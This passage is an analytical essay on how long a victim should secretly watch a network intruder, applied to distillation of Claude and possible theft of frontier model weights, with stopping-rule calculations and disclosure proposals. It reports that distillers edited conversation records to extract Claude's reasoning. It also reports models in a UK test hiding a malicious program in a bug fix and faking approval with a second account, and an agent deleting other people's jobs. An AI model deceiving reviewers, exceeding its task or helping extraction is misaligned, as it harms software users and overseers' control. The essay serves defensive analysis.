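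The agencies wrote that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that being aware of the activity is not the same as directing it, and SecureWorld notes that the advisory offers no direct evidence of state involvement. The six companies are therefore harder to treat as state intruders than the hackers behind Snake, which weakens the counterintelligence argument for watching them in secret.

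The advisory's dates also need some caution. It lists models that DeepSeek copied "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. The agencies may have combined two separate periods. Such a mistake would not undermine the whole accusation, but it would give the named companies something to dispute.

The agencies gave up some surprise by publishing their advice. They advised developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and for subscriptions with far more use than one customer would need. A distiller can respond by starting slowly and spreading its requests over more accounts.

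The agencies also recommended that developers subtly alter the answers their models give suspected distillers without telling them, for example by giving shallower reasoning or reaching the correct answer by a different route. This resembles feeding a spy false files, but the agencies published the advice, so distillers can now expect it.

That probably did less harm than it seems to have done. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies already tested the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures, and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one. Altered answers can still hinder distillers who know about them, because checking millions of answers takes time and money. The greater danger may be to innocent customers. The Next Web notes that a developer acting only on suspicion will sometimes give ordinary customers worse answers, and that they will have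 no way of knowing. The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers about such changes, but a developer first has to work out which heavy users are researchers.

Much of the story was already public. Microsoft's researchers had seen people apparently linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024, according to Just Security. In February 2026 OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a congressional committee, as Mahmood recalled in testimony to the same committee, and Anthropic named the three companies it accused. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that a White House memo in April made the accusation against China-based actors generally. A State Department cable then asked diplomats to raise the matter abroad and mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar. By September the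 companies almost certainly knew that someone had noticed.

The agencies gained a common account that developers and cloud companies could check against their own records. Each developer sees only the requests to its own models, while a proxy network may be copying from four developers at once. If developers compare customer accounts and payment details, they can find connections that none would see alone. Anthropic was already sharing technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities in February. But SecureWorld observes that the advisory does not say who should organise wider sharing among competitors or what legal protection they would have.

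Publication also harmed relations between the two countries, though that harm is hard to separate from their wider dispute. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's development in AI. Ten days after the advisory, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

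On balance the agencies were right to publish. Most of what they revealed was already known or easy to guess, and several companies were still targets of the copying and could defend themselves better with the details. The agencies could perhaps have sent the detection methods to developers privately and published only the names.

### Defences that still work when announced

A month later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported much better results. Early evidence suggested that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before answering.

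Distillers particularly want this reasoning because it teaches a model how to solve a problem. 许 reports that in Anthropic's tests, a model trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on a standard programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent. Hiding the full reasoning lowers the copied model's score by nearly nine points, but the model is still useful.

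Anthropic made Claude's reasoning harder to extract. Distillers had edited the record of earlier conversations to make Claude reveal its reasoning, and new customers who connect their own software to Claude can no longer do this. An automatic filter blocks other attempts to get the reasoning, such as asking Claude to translate it, and wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand. Customers who keep trying face tighter limits and have to pay for the blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after the copying began.

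Anthropic could announce most of these measures with little loss of effect, because a distiller who reads about them still cannot edit the conversation or avoid the charge. Altered answers, however, work best if the distiller does not notice them, and the FBI's tool against Snake also depended on secrecy. A defender whose protections work even when disclosed has less reason to keep quiet about the people it is defending against.

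Anthropic can measure only the distillers it recognises, so the 90 to 99 percent is not the share of all copying that has stopped. Better-disguised distillers may be missing from the count. Martindale also says it remains hard to stop distillers from buying other people's conversations with a model. And distillers can turn to a developer with weaker defences, which is partly why Anthropic published its methods and urged others to adopt similar ones.

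### Has anyone stolen the weights of a frontier model?

As of early December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The distillers obtained Claude's answers and trained their own models on them. The hacker who breached OpenAI reached discussions about the technology but not the systems that held the models. American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets, but those secrets concerned the company's chips and data centres.

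The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. OpenAI's breach stayed out of the news for about fifteen months, until people told a newspaper about it. A developer whose weights were stolen might keep quiet for similar commercial reasons, or because investigators had asked it to. It might also not know about the theft, as OPM did not know about its second intruder for almost a year.

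There also seems to be no public case in which investigators asked an AI developer to leave a state intruder inside the developer's network. Anthropic's espionage case comes closest, but those hackers were using Anthropic's product to attack others, and the company began banning them within days. Anyone deciding how long to watch an intruder near a frontier model's weights will therefore have to reason from cases in which other things were stolen.

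## Calculating when to stop watching

Jeff Wagner of OPM judged from experience that the danger of evicting an intruder too early had passed and the danger of waiting too long had begun. Mathematicians call this kind of choice an optimal stopping problem. Each day, a person can stop and keep what they have gained, or continue and risk losing more than the next day brings. In *Optimal Timing in Dynamic and Robust Attacker Engagement During Advanced Persistent Threats*, Pawlick, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to a defender who has found an intruder and must decide when to eject them. They concluded that the defender should stop watching when too little remains to be learned, and derived a formula for that threshold.

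### Real machines and decoys

In their model, the intruder moves from machine to machine through a network of real systems and decoys. The defender learns only while the intruder is in a decoy, and suffers damage only while the intruder is on a real machine. The intruder cannot tell the two apart. The defender always knows which kind of machine the intruder is on, but not where the intruder will go next.

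| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *R* | Value of everything the defender could still learn about the intruder |
| *v* | Value of what the defender learns per day while the intruder is in a decoy |
| *m* | Daily cost of running and monitoring the decoy |
| *c* | Average daily damage while the intruder is on a real machine |
| *p* | Share of machines that are real, and so the chance that the next one is |
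| *T* | Days the intruder spends on each machine |

*R* starts at a fixed total and falls as the defender learns. Pawlick and colleagues suggest estimating *c* by listing the weaknesses of each real machine and multiplying the damage each weakness would allow by the chance that the intruder exploits it.

### Deriving the threshold

While the intruder is in a decoy, each day of watching brings information worth *v* and costs *m*. If *v* is larger than *m*, the defender should keep watching until there is nothing left to learn. If the intruder tries to move on before then, the defender should let them, because it can still eject them at the next machine before they do any damage.

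While the intruder is on a real machine, the defender learns nothing and loses *c* a day. The only reason to wait is that the intruder may enter a decoy next. A defender who ejected the intruder halfway through the visit would have lost *c* for each day of waiting and gained nothing. So the defender should either eject the intruder at once or let them finish the visit and move on.

Each move leads to a decoy with probability 1 − *p*. Counting the current machine, the intruder therefore passes through an average of 1/(1 − *p*) real machines before reaching a decoy. The intruder spends *T* days on each, so the expected damage is:

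*cT* / (1 − *p*)

Once the intruder is in a decoy, the defender needs *R*/*v* days to learn the rest, and gains *v* − *m* on each of those days. If one visit is long enough, the benefit is:

*R*(*v* − *m*) / *v*

The threshold, *K*, is the value of *R* at which the benefit equals the damage:

*K* = [*cT* / (1 − *p*)] × [*v* / (*v* − *m*)]

The defender should let the intruder continue if more than *K* remains to be learned, and eject the intruder from the real machine immediately if less remains. When monitoring costs nothing, the second bracket equals one, and *K* is the damage the defender expects before the intruder next enters a decoy.

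Pawlick and colleagues simulated a network of 16 real machines and 4 decoys, so *p* is 0.8 and the intruder visits an average of five real machines before a decoy. If nine in ten machines were real, the average would be ten and the threshold would double. Under the formula, the threshold rises with the share of real machines, which makes more sense than the paper's commentary on the formula, where the threshold falls.

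If the defender needs several decoy visits to learn everything, the threshold is higher, because the intruder may do more damage between visits. An intruder who picks machines at random spends a share *p* of their time on real ones. If *pc* is at least as large as (1 − *p*)(*v* − *m*), the defender loses at least as much as they gain on an average day, and should never tolerate the intruder on a real machine, however much information remains.

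The rule maximises the average result, so it can turn out badly in a particular case. By following it, the defender ejected the intruder close to the best moment in three of five simulated attacks. But in one attack, the intruder spent a long time on real machines and the defender lost heavily.

### An example with learning that declines

Few of the victims described so far had a network of decoys. Most watched intruders on real machines, where they learned more about the intruders each day but also lost more to them. A defender in that position can compare what they expect to learn from one more day of watching with what they expect to lose.

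Suppose, for illustration, that the defender could learn information worth 500 units in total, and that each day of watching reveals a fifth of what remains. The defender gains 100 units on the first day, 80 on the second, 64 on the third, and 100 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ on day *n*. Suppose also that the expected loss is 20 units every day.

| Day | Left to learn that morning | Learned that day | Net gain if the daily loss is 20 | Net gain if the daily loss is 40 |
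|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | +80 | +60 |
| 5 | 205 | 41 | +21 | +1 |
| 6 | 164 | 33 | +13 | −7 |
| 8 | 105 | 21 | +1 | −19 |
| 9 | 84 | 17 | −3 | −23 |

With a daily loss of 20 units, the defender should watch for eight days and then evict the intruder. By then they have learned 416 units of information and lost 160. They give up the remaining 84 because on each further day they would lose more than they learned. Each day reveals a fifth of what remains, so the threshold for stopping is again five times the daily loss, here 100 units left to learn.

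If the daily loss doubles to 40, the defender should stop after five days, which is only three days earlier, because the amount learned each day takes about three days to halve. If each day revealed only a twentieth of what remained, halving would take about two weeks, and doubling the loss would bring the eviction forward by about two weeks. The proper length of an investigation therefore depends more on the estimate of the victims' losses when progress is slower.

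### If the defender has missed a second foothold

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the intruder has a second way in, through which the victim loses a further 40 units a day. Whether the defender should then stop watching sooner depends on whether the eviction would close that second way in too.

If the eviction would also close the hidden route, for example because the defender will rebuild every machine, each day of waiting adds an expected loss of 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 units. The defender should then stop watching after five days instead of eight.

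If the eviction would close only the known routes, the hidden losses continue whether or not the defender evicts the intruder, so they do not affect the comparison. Watching may even become more valuable, because it might reveal the other route. Suppose each further day of watching has a 5 percent chance of revealing it, and that finding it before the eviction would save 200 units. Each day is then worth 10 units more, and the defender should watch for up to 11 days.

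Before choosing a date, a victim should check which ways into its network the planned eviction would leave open. At OPM, for example, carrying out the "Big Bang" eviction earlier would probably not have stopped the second intruder.

### When the defender does not know where the intruder is

Real defenders often have only a stream of alerts, many of them false. Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, proved that a threshold still works for such a defender if stronger alerts are better evidence of an intrusion. The threshold now applies to the defender's estimated probability that an intrusion is under way. *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target Defence* (2025) reaches a similar result.

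Hammar and Stadler's defender has seven measures, ranging from revoking login certificates to blocking all outside traffic. The threshold for acting is lowest for the first and mildest measure and never falls from one measure to the next. Defenders can therefore justify small precautions on weak evidence, but need to be more confident before doing something drastic. The proof assumes that the attacker sees everything the defender sees, so these precautions don't depend on secrecy.

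*ADAPTD* (Kim, Zhu and Dán, 2026) studies a defender who can block traffic from a suspect part of the network before deciding on a full eviction. The defender estimates the intruder's position from alerts, simulates what is likely to happen next, and evicts the intruder when continued blocking would cost more than eviction. Eviction is expensive because it means reinstalling the computers in every part of the network.

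In the simulations, adding blocking to eviction reduced the average cost of an attack by about 9 percent when each part of the network tracked its own alerts. When the defender pooled all the alerts, the reduction was only 2 percent, well within the margin of error. Blocking therefore seems most useful to a defender with a poor overall view of the network.

Their defender has a reason to wait even if it learns nothing about the intruder, because the alarm may be false and the eviction unnecessary. That reason is much weaker once a victim has confirmed the intrusion. The victim will then have to evict the intruder sooner or later, and waiting helps only if it makes the eviction cheaper or more thorough.

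*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) models a defender with even less information, who receives no alerts between visits and assumes that the intruder could be anywhere except at the critical asset. The entire loss occurs when the intruder reaches that asset.

If the intruder makes an average of two moves for every visit by the defender, there is a 2/3 chance that the intruder moves next. The chance that the intruder completes *n* moves before the defender returns is therefore (2/3)ⁿ, or 44 percent for an asset two steps away and 13 percent for one five steps away. If the defender thinks these distances are equally likely, the risk is the average of the two, about 29 percent. Assuming the intruder is still five steps away would underestimate that risk by more than half.

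The defender can reduce this risk without finding the intruder. On a warehouse robot's network, the intruder's chance of success was 2.5 percent when the defender protected the five best points, and 16.7 percent when the defender protected the shortest routes. The best points were close to the critical assets or on routes that many attacks had to use. Kouam and Rass assume that sensors never fail, so real protection would be weaker.

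These models assign no value to learning about an intruder, so they can't be used on their own to determine how long a counterintelligence watch should last. They mainly change the estimate of what the defender could lose by watching. A defender who doesn't know where the intruder is should average that loss over the possible positions, and should usually reduce the possible damage before continuing to watch.

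### Which assumptions real cases break

The eight-day answer assumes that:

- gains and losses share one unit;
- the watcher bears the losses;
- the intruder does not notice;
- harm builds up gradually;
- learning declines steadily;
- the defender can evict the intruder on the chosen day.

No watch from Berkeley to Anthropic meets all these conditions.

At the Postal Service, investigators would have had to compare knowledge of an intruder with the exposure of 800,000 Social Security numbers. There is no agreed way to value either, but that does not justify leaving the losses out, because the rule requires only a rough ratio between the two. In the example, getting that ratio wrong by a factor of two moves the eviction by about three days. Officials can calculate the eviction date for a low and a high estimate of the losses and see whether the difference matters.

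**Who bears the losses.** Suppose the investigators who choose the date count only a quarter of the daily loss because the rest falls on other people. They will count 5 units a day instead of 20 and watch for 14 days instead of 8. The six extra days produce information worth 62 units and losses of 120, but the investigators count only 30 of those losses and see a gain. Postal workers and the businesses that REvil locked out of their files were in the position of these other people.

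An intruder who notices they are being watched may dig in or do damage before the defender evicts them. If there is a 5 percent chance of this each day and the resulting loss would be 200 units, the expected daily loss rises from 20 to 30 units, and the defender should stop watching after six days. The risk that the intruder will just leave is no reason to evict them sooner, because eviction would also stop the defender learning from them.

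Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Adaptive Honeypot Engagement through Reinforcement Learning of Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, point out that an intruder who recognises a decoy may also stay and behave misleadingly, so that the defender believes they are still learning when the information has become worthless or harmful. The intruder could also break out of the decoys into real systems. Tighter controls make this less likely but also let the defender learn less. The New York Times's intruders had probably noticed something, so a calculation that assumed they were unaware would have been too optimistic.

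**Gradual harm.** The assumption of a constant daily loss best fits MiniMax's copying of Claude. It fits the Postal Service theft badly, because the employee records were lost in one large file. In such a theft, the danger rises sharply as the intruder approaches the file, and there may be little left to protect afterwards. The same would be true of an AI model's weights.

**Steady learning.** Huang and Zhu doubt that a defender can know how much there is to learn, or that a maximum exists. The daily comparison partly avoids this problem because it needs only an estimate for the next day. But that estimate may be wrong if learning is uneven. At Berkeley, the staff completed the trace in a single session after months of recording, so a rule based only on the previous week's progress might have ended the watch too soon.

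Hope for a breakthrough can also keep a watch going indefinitely. A 2 percent daily chance of a discovery worth 1,000 units adds 20 units to the value of every day. In the example, that alone covers the daily loss, so investigators who followed the calculation would never stop. They should record their estimate of the chance of a breakthrough at the start and lower it as days pass without one, unless something specific has improved their prospects. They should do the same for a planned takedown.

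**Readiness to evict.** Pawlick and colleagues assume the defender can eject the intruder instantly and at no cost, but the Postal Service took about three weeks. If preparation takes three days, the defender in the example has to begin by the morning of day six to finish on day eight. Beginning on the first day is better, because the estimated daily loss may double overnight, and a defender with no plan ready will keep losing at the higher rate while preparing one.

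## When the stolen asset is a frontier model

The weights of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the best available, are effectively one very large file. An intruder probably can't run the model with even nine tenths of the file, but can run it for years without coming back once the copy is complete. The case for watching the intruder therefore depends mostly on how much of the file they have already copied.

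| State of the theft | What watching can still teach | What eviction can still prevent | Whom silence harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder has not finished copying | Ways in, tools, perhaps the intruder's employer | The theft itself | Other developers with the same weakness |
| The intruder has a full copy, but nobody has seen it in use | Where the copy runs and who has it | Theft of the next model, research and code | Also software makers and governments that could prepare |
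| Somebody is using the copy or passing it on | How they use it, and against whom | Further thefts only | Also the people under attack |

### How long a copy takes

Developers seldom publish the size of their models, so this calculation is illustrative. A model with a trillion weights, each taking two bytes, fills two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. An intruder could copy it in about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, a speed many home internet connections reach, or in about 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second. If the intruder first rounds the weights so that each takes a quarter of the space, which makes the model somewhat worse, copying it at the slower speed takes about 11 hours.

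In 2014 OPM watched its first intruder for 68 days, and the Postal Service kept quiet about its own breach for 60. An intruder can take two terabytes in 60 days at only 3.1 megabits per second, roughly the traffic of one video call. With that much time, an intruder could copy the data quickly before anyone acted, or slowly enough that nobody noticed.

Developers can slow the copying by limiting how much data can leave their network. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger includes such limits among ten protections for Claude's weights. If a developer held an intruder to 5.5 gigabytes a day, copying a two-terabyte file would take a year, and the intruder would get about 2 percent of it in a week of being watched. The loss would then be gradual enough to weigh day by day.

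The limits on network traffic help only on the routes they cover, so they would not stop an employee from carrying the model out on a disk. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on security inside AI companies, Anthropic enforces its limits in the network, whereas the stricter standard calls for enforcing them in hardware. An intruder who controls the network equipment might be able to remove limits enforced in the network, and the Chinese hackers described in the thirteen-country advisory of 2025 specialised in routers.

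### Which intruders developers can keep out

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND set out five levels of security for model weights. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the leading state hackers, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority ones. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attackers at level 5 as having a state's infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public.

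The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact rating, but Anthropic itself wrote in August that state hackers using new chains of unknown flaws were "out of scope" for its protections, and that no frontier developer could stop them.

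The gap will be hard to close. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* cites Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security. She said they would have to isolate systems from outside networks and restrict what employees can see, which could slow their research. Anthropic also expects thieves to want weights more as it closes other routes, such as distillation.

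A developer at level 3 that finds a state intruder should doubt that it has found everything the intruder did. Anthropic's August report gives a relevant example, though it involved no intruder. An employee whose AI use nobody was logging gave a task to an AI agent on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. A spy using that employee's account would presumably have avoided deleting anything, and so might have gone unnoticed.

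According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats. Until a developer can do that, it is in much the same position as OPM was in 2014.

An AI lab may also struggle to hide from a hacker that it is watching them. Stoll's staff at Berkeley kept their investigation secret by talking in person. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that people keep applying for its jobs under false identities. If the hacker has an accomplice on the staff, phone calls and meetings may be no safer than email.

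### Before the intruder has everything

A developer that catches an intruder before the theft is complete should cut off access to the weights at once. In the earlier example of when to stop watching, the first and most informative day was worth 100 units. If losing the weights would do 10,000 units of harm, a 1 percent chance that the intruder finishes that day cancels the gain. The harm from losing a frontier model could be far more than a hundred times the value of a day's watching.

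In April 2026, Anthropic contained a smaller incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic found after an outside tip that a few contractors had used a flaw to get a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They could send the model requests but not copy it, and Anthropic could read the logs afterwards, so it gave up little by acting at once.

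Keeping an unfinished theft from the public is easy to defend, because almost nobody outside could do anything about it. It is much harder to defend not telling other developers, who could use a warning the same day. They may use the same cloud companies, contractors and software, and an intelligence service that wants one company's model probably wants its competitors' too.

### The case for silence after the theft

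Once the intruder has the whole model file, eviction cannot bring it back. Eviction can still protect the next model, so the developer should prepare for it as any other victim would. Deciding whether to announce the theft is harder, and investigators have better reasons for silence when a model is stolen than they had in the Postal Service case.

Investigators may be able to find the stolen copy, because a thief has to store the weights somewhere and needs suitable chips to run them. The FBI followed Snake's traffic from one relay to the next, and it might follow a stolen model in the same way. If an allied agency is already inside the thief's network, as the Dutch were in Moscow, it may see who receives the model and what they ask it to do. Publicly announcing the theft would give the thief a reason to move the weights and look for spies.

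An agency that found the stolen copy might delete it or persuade a cloud company to shut down the servers. Deletion prevents much more harm if the thief has made no backup, so its expected benefit falls quickly. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance on the first day that only one copy exists, and that this chance halves every day. Suppose also that deleting the only copy would prevent 1,000 units of harm, and that each day of silence adds 10.

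| Days until the agency can act | Chance that only one copy exists | Expected benefit | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 150 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 38 | 30 |
| 4 | 1.9% | 19 | 40 |
| 7 | 0.2% | 2 | 70 |

With the table's invented numbers, silence makes sense only if the agency can act within three days, even assuming the operation always succeeds. A competent intelligence service would probably back up the stolen model within hours. An agency that wants this option has to prepare before any theft happens.

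Publicity might also make the thief use the model sooner. Intelligence services tend to save their best hacking tools for important targets, because each use could expose the tool. A service that thinks nobody has noticed the theft might treat the model the same way and share it with few people. After an announcement, software makers would hurry to fix the flaws the model can find, so the service would have reason to exploit them first. It might also pass the model to allies, since the theft would no longer be secret.

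This is the best argument for silence, but it too supports staying silent for days better than for months, because the thief has a reason to hurry anyway. A stolen model saved for a year will be obsolete. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government estimate that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months.

Tracking the stolen copy has limits too. A small team of hackers might need only a few servers, which are easy to hide. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, also point out that access to weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model. The thief's engineers would still know those techniques after a raid on the data centre.

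### What the thief can do meanwhile

Developers keep some of their protections outside the weights. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released in June 2026, have identical weights, but Fable 5 comes with more classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Anybody can use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 is for invited organisations. Somebody who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5, without the classifiers of either.

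Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the results of that training are stored in the weights, and a thief can weaken them with more training. The thief may not need to, because developers keep versions for safety tests that never learned to refuse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned OpenAI's board about the company's security, wrote in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a thief could get around any safety layers. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) gives the same warning about the weaknesses reported that December.

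The outside protections seem to matter. In June, Anthropic called its safeguards against hacking extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes hackers misusing its weaker models between December 2025 and August 2026, but found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. Anthropic disrupted the activity in each case, but it could not do that to somebody running a stolen copy, who has no account to close and leaves no record on Anthropic's servers.

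A model without safeguards can also do damage that its user did not ask for. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with normal safeguards off and internet access on. In ten runs the models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious, a model tried to hide a malicious program in a genuine bug fix for a public software project, and used a second account to make it look as if someone had approved the change. Anthropic was still investigating in August. A thief with less experience than the institute might cause something similar by accident, and nobody would know to look for it.

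If a theft is kept secret, the people who maintain widely used software do not know about this danger, and they have little time to react. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from finding a flaw to confirming that an attack on it works has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. If maintainers knew of a theft, they could repair the most exposed systems first, release fixes as soon as they were ready and disconnect machines they could not fix. They cannot set those priorities properly if they believe that only the developer and its partners have the model.

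Keeping a theft secret could also lead governments to make worse mistakes. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended the models for all customers and restored them on 1 July. Nothing suggests that anyone had stolen the weights. But if a foreign service had held a copy, it could have used the model during those 19 days while American and allied defenders could not. Officials drafting such an order need to know about any theft, but the investigators who know may work in a different department.

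The public may not know that the stolen model exists. In August 2026, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily but it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If a thief took a model like that and the developer stayed silent, even well-informed outsiders would underestimate what the thief could do.

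### Two months in the spring of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld the model from the public because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. It released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, on 9 June (Willison, 2026). The gap of 63 days is close to the length of both federal silences in 2014.

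If a thief had begun copying Mythos Preview on 7 April at 100 megabits per second, the copy would have been complete on 9 April. If Anthropic had stayed quiet for as long as the Postal Service did, it would have announced the theft on 8 June, the day before it released Fable 5. The thief would have had an unrestricted copy for almost all of the period when defenders were supposed to have a head start.

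The head start would still have had some value. Glasswing's members were already repairing software, and each repair would also have protected the software's users from the thief. But the members would have planned their work assuming that hackers had nothing comparable, and organisations outside the programme would have had less reason to hurry.

Defenders probably need more than two months. Anthropic delayed the general release until Fable 5's safeguards were ready, not until defenders had finished their repairs, and even then it kept Mythos 5 restricted. In late August, more than 100 signatories of an open letter still warned of a "limited window" to prepare, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*.

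Stealing a frontier model may give the thief a lead of only a few months, because hackers may soon be able to download a similar model legally. RUSI, a British security research institute, notes that some models with public weights are closing in on the frontier in hacking tests, and the blogger who summarised Anthropic's report thinks that one already equals Mythos 5. Such a short lead would reduce the total harm of a theft but concentrate most of it in the first months, when an investigative silence would be in force.

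### Once somebody is using the copy

Investigators who see a stolen model in use can learn whom the thief is attacking and perhaps how to recognise the model's work. They should pass both on to the targets. Anthropic could ban the hackers' accounts in the espionage campaign of 2025, but a developer can't shut off a stolen copy, so the targets have only their own defences to rely on.

Investigators may still have secrets to protect, such as a source inside the thief's organisation or a behaviour that identifies the stolen model. They can withhold these, as Mandiant did with some of its indicators for APT1, and still announce the theft and describe what the model can do.

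If the thief has sold the model or posted it online, even that reason for silence mostly disappears. No operation can recover every copy, and criminals who have the model will use it whether or not anyone announces the theft. Staying quiet after that would serve commercial interests rather than an investigation.

### Ways to watch and still limit the harm

The most useful compromise between full silence and a press release is for the developer to cut off the intruder's access to the weights but keep watching the intruder elsewhere. Losing access could tip the intruder off unless there is an ordinary excuse for it. The State Department described its 2014 shutdown as maintenance, and an AI developer could say it was moving a model to new machines. Anthropic already requires two people to approve access to weights and makes privileged users of its cloud systems log in again every hour, so an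 intruder who loses access might blame rules like these.

This is easier with an unreleased model than with one that serves millions of customers, because a public model has to be stored on many machines, often in several companies' data centres. Anthropic acknowledges that those companies' security is uneven. For a public model, the developer may have to limit all large transfers at once and accept that the intruder will probably notice.

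A developer could also plant decoy weights, though there seems to be no public case of this. A two-terabyte decoy would take an intruder about 44 hours to copy at 100 megabits per second. It would also work as an alarm, like Stoll's decoy files, because no employee would have a reason to open it.

Fooling the thief for longer is difficult. A file of random numbers would be exposed the first time somebody tried to run it as a model. A weaker model would run, but if the real one is publicly available, the thief could ask both the same questions and compare the answers. Decoys should therefore work best for unreleased models. The developer could train the decoy to give an odd answer to one secret question, which would help investigators recognise it if it turned up in somebody's product. The decoy should not be a model whose theft would matter.

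Confidential warnings help outsiders the most with the least risk to an operation, as long as few people receive them. If each recipient independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the news, the chance of a leak is about 10 percent with 10 recipients and 63 percent with 100. The developer could tell security chiefs at the other frontier developers and a few software maintainers within a day, then tell more people as the operation ends or the danger grows. RAND has outlined an arrangement in which AI companies regulate themselves but share intelligence with the government, which could provide a channel for these warnings.

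Many recipients don't need to hear about the theft. Another AI developer can close a security hole if it knows where the hole is. Unlike most earlier victims, the developer whose model was stolen has the same weights as the thief, so it can search for the flaws the thief is likely to find and give software maintainers extra access to the model. In the spring of 2026, for example, Anthropic could have expanded Project Glasswing without giving a theft as the reason. But people work faster when they know an enemy has the model, so the developer should tell those responsible for the most critical software about the theft.

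### Deadlines for telling the authorities

State laws only weakly limit a developer's ability to keep a theft quiet. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to tell an authority if lives are in imminent danger. New York's law gives them 72 hours. Neither law seems to let investigators postpone the report, unlike the securities rule, which lets the attorney general delay disclosure by public companies.

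In practice this may matter little. The reports go to officials rather than the public, so a developer can file one without alerting the thief. California also counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer could lose a frontier model and have no duty to report it under that provision until then.

A developer and an agency that want to stay silent should set their own limit, much shorter than the 30 days the securities rule allows at first. Three days would suit a theft that nobody has yet exploited. Any renewal should require approval from an outside reviewer who has seen a date for the operation, an estimate of the harm and a list of the people investigators have warned. The silence should end early if somebody uses the stolen model, the news leaks or the operation falls through.

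The person who approves a renewal should work for neither the developer nor the investigating agency, and must understand what the model can do. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models and could supply such a person. The center is still part of the government, so somebody who maintains widely used software should also join the review. Both people would need security clearances before any theft, because a three-day limit would leave no time to arrange them.
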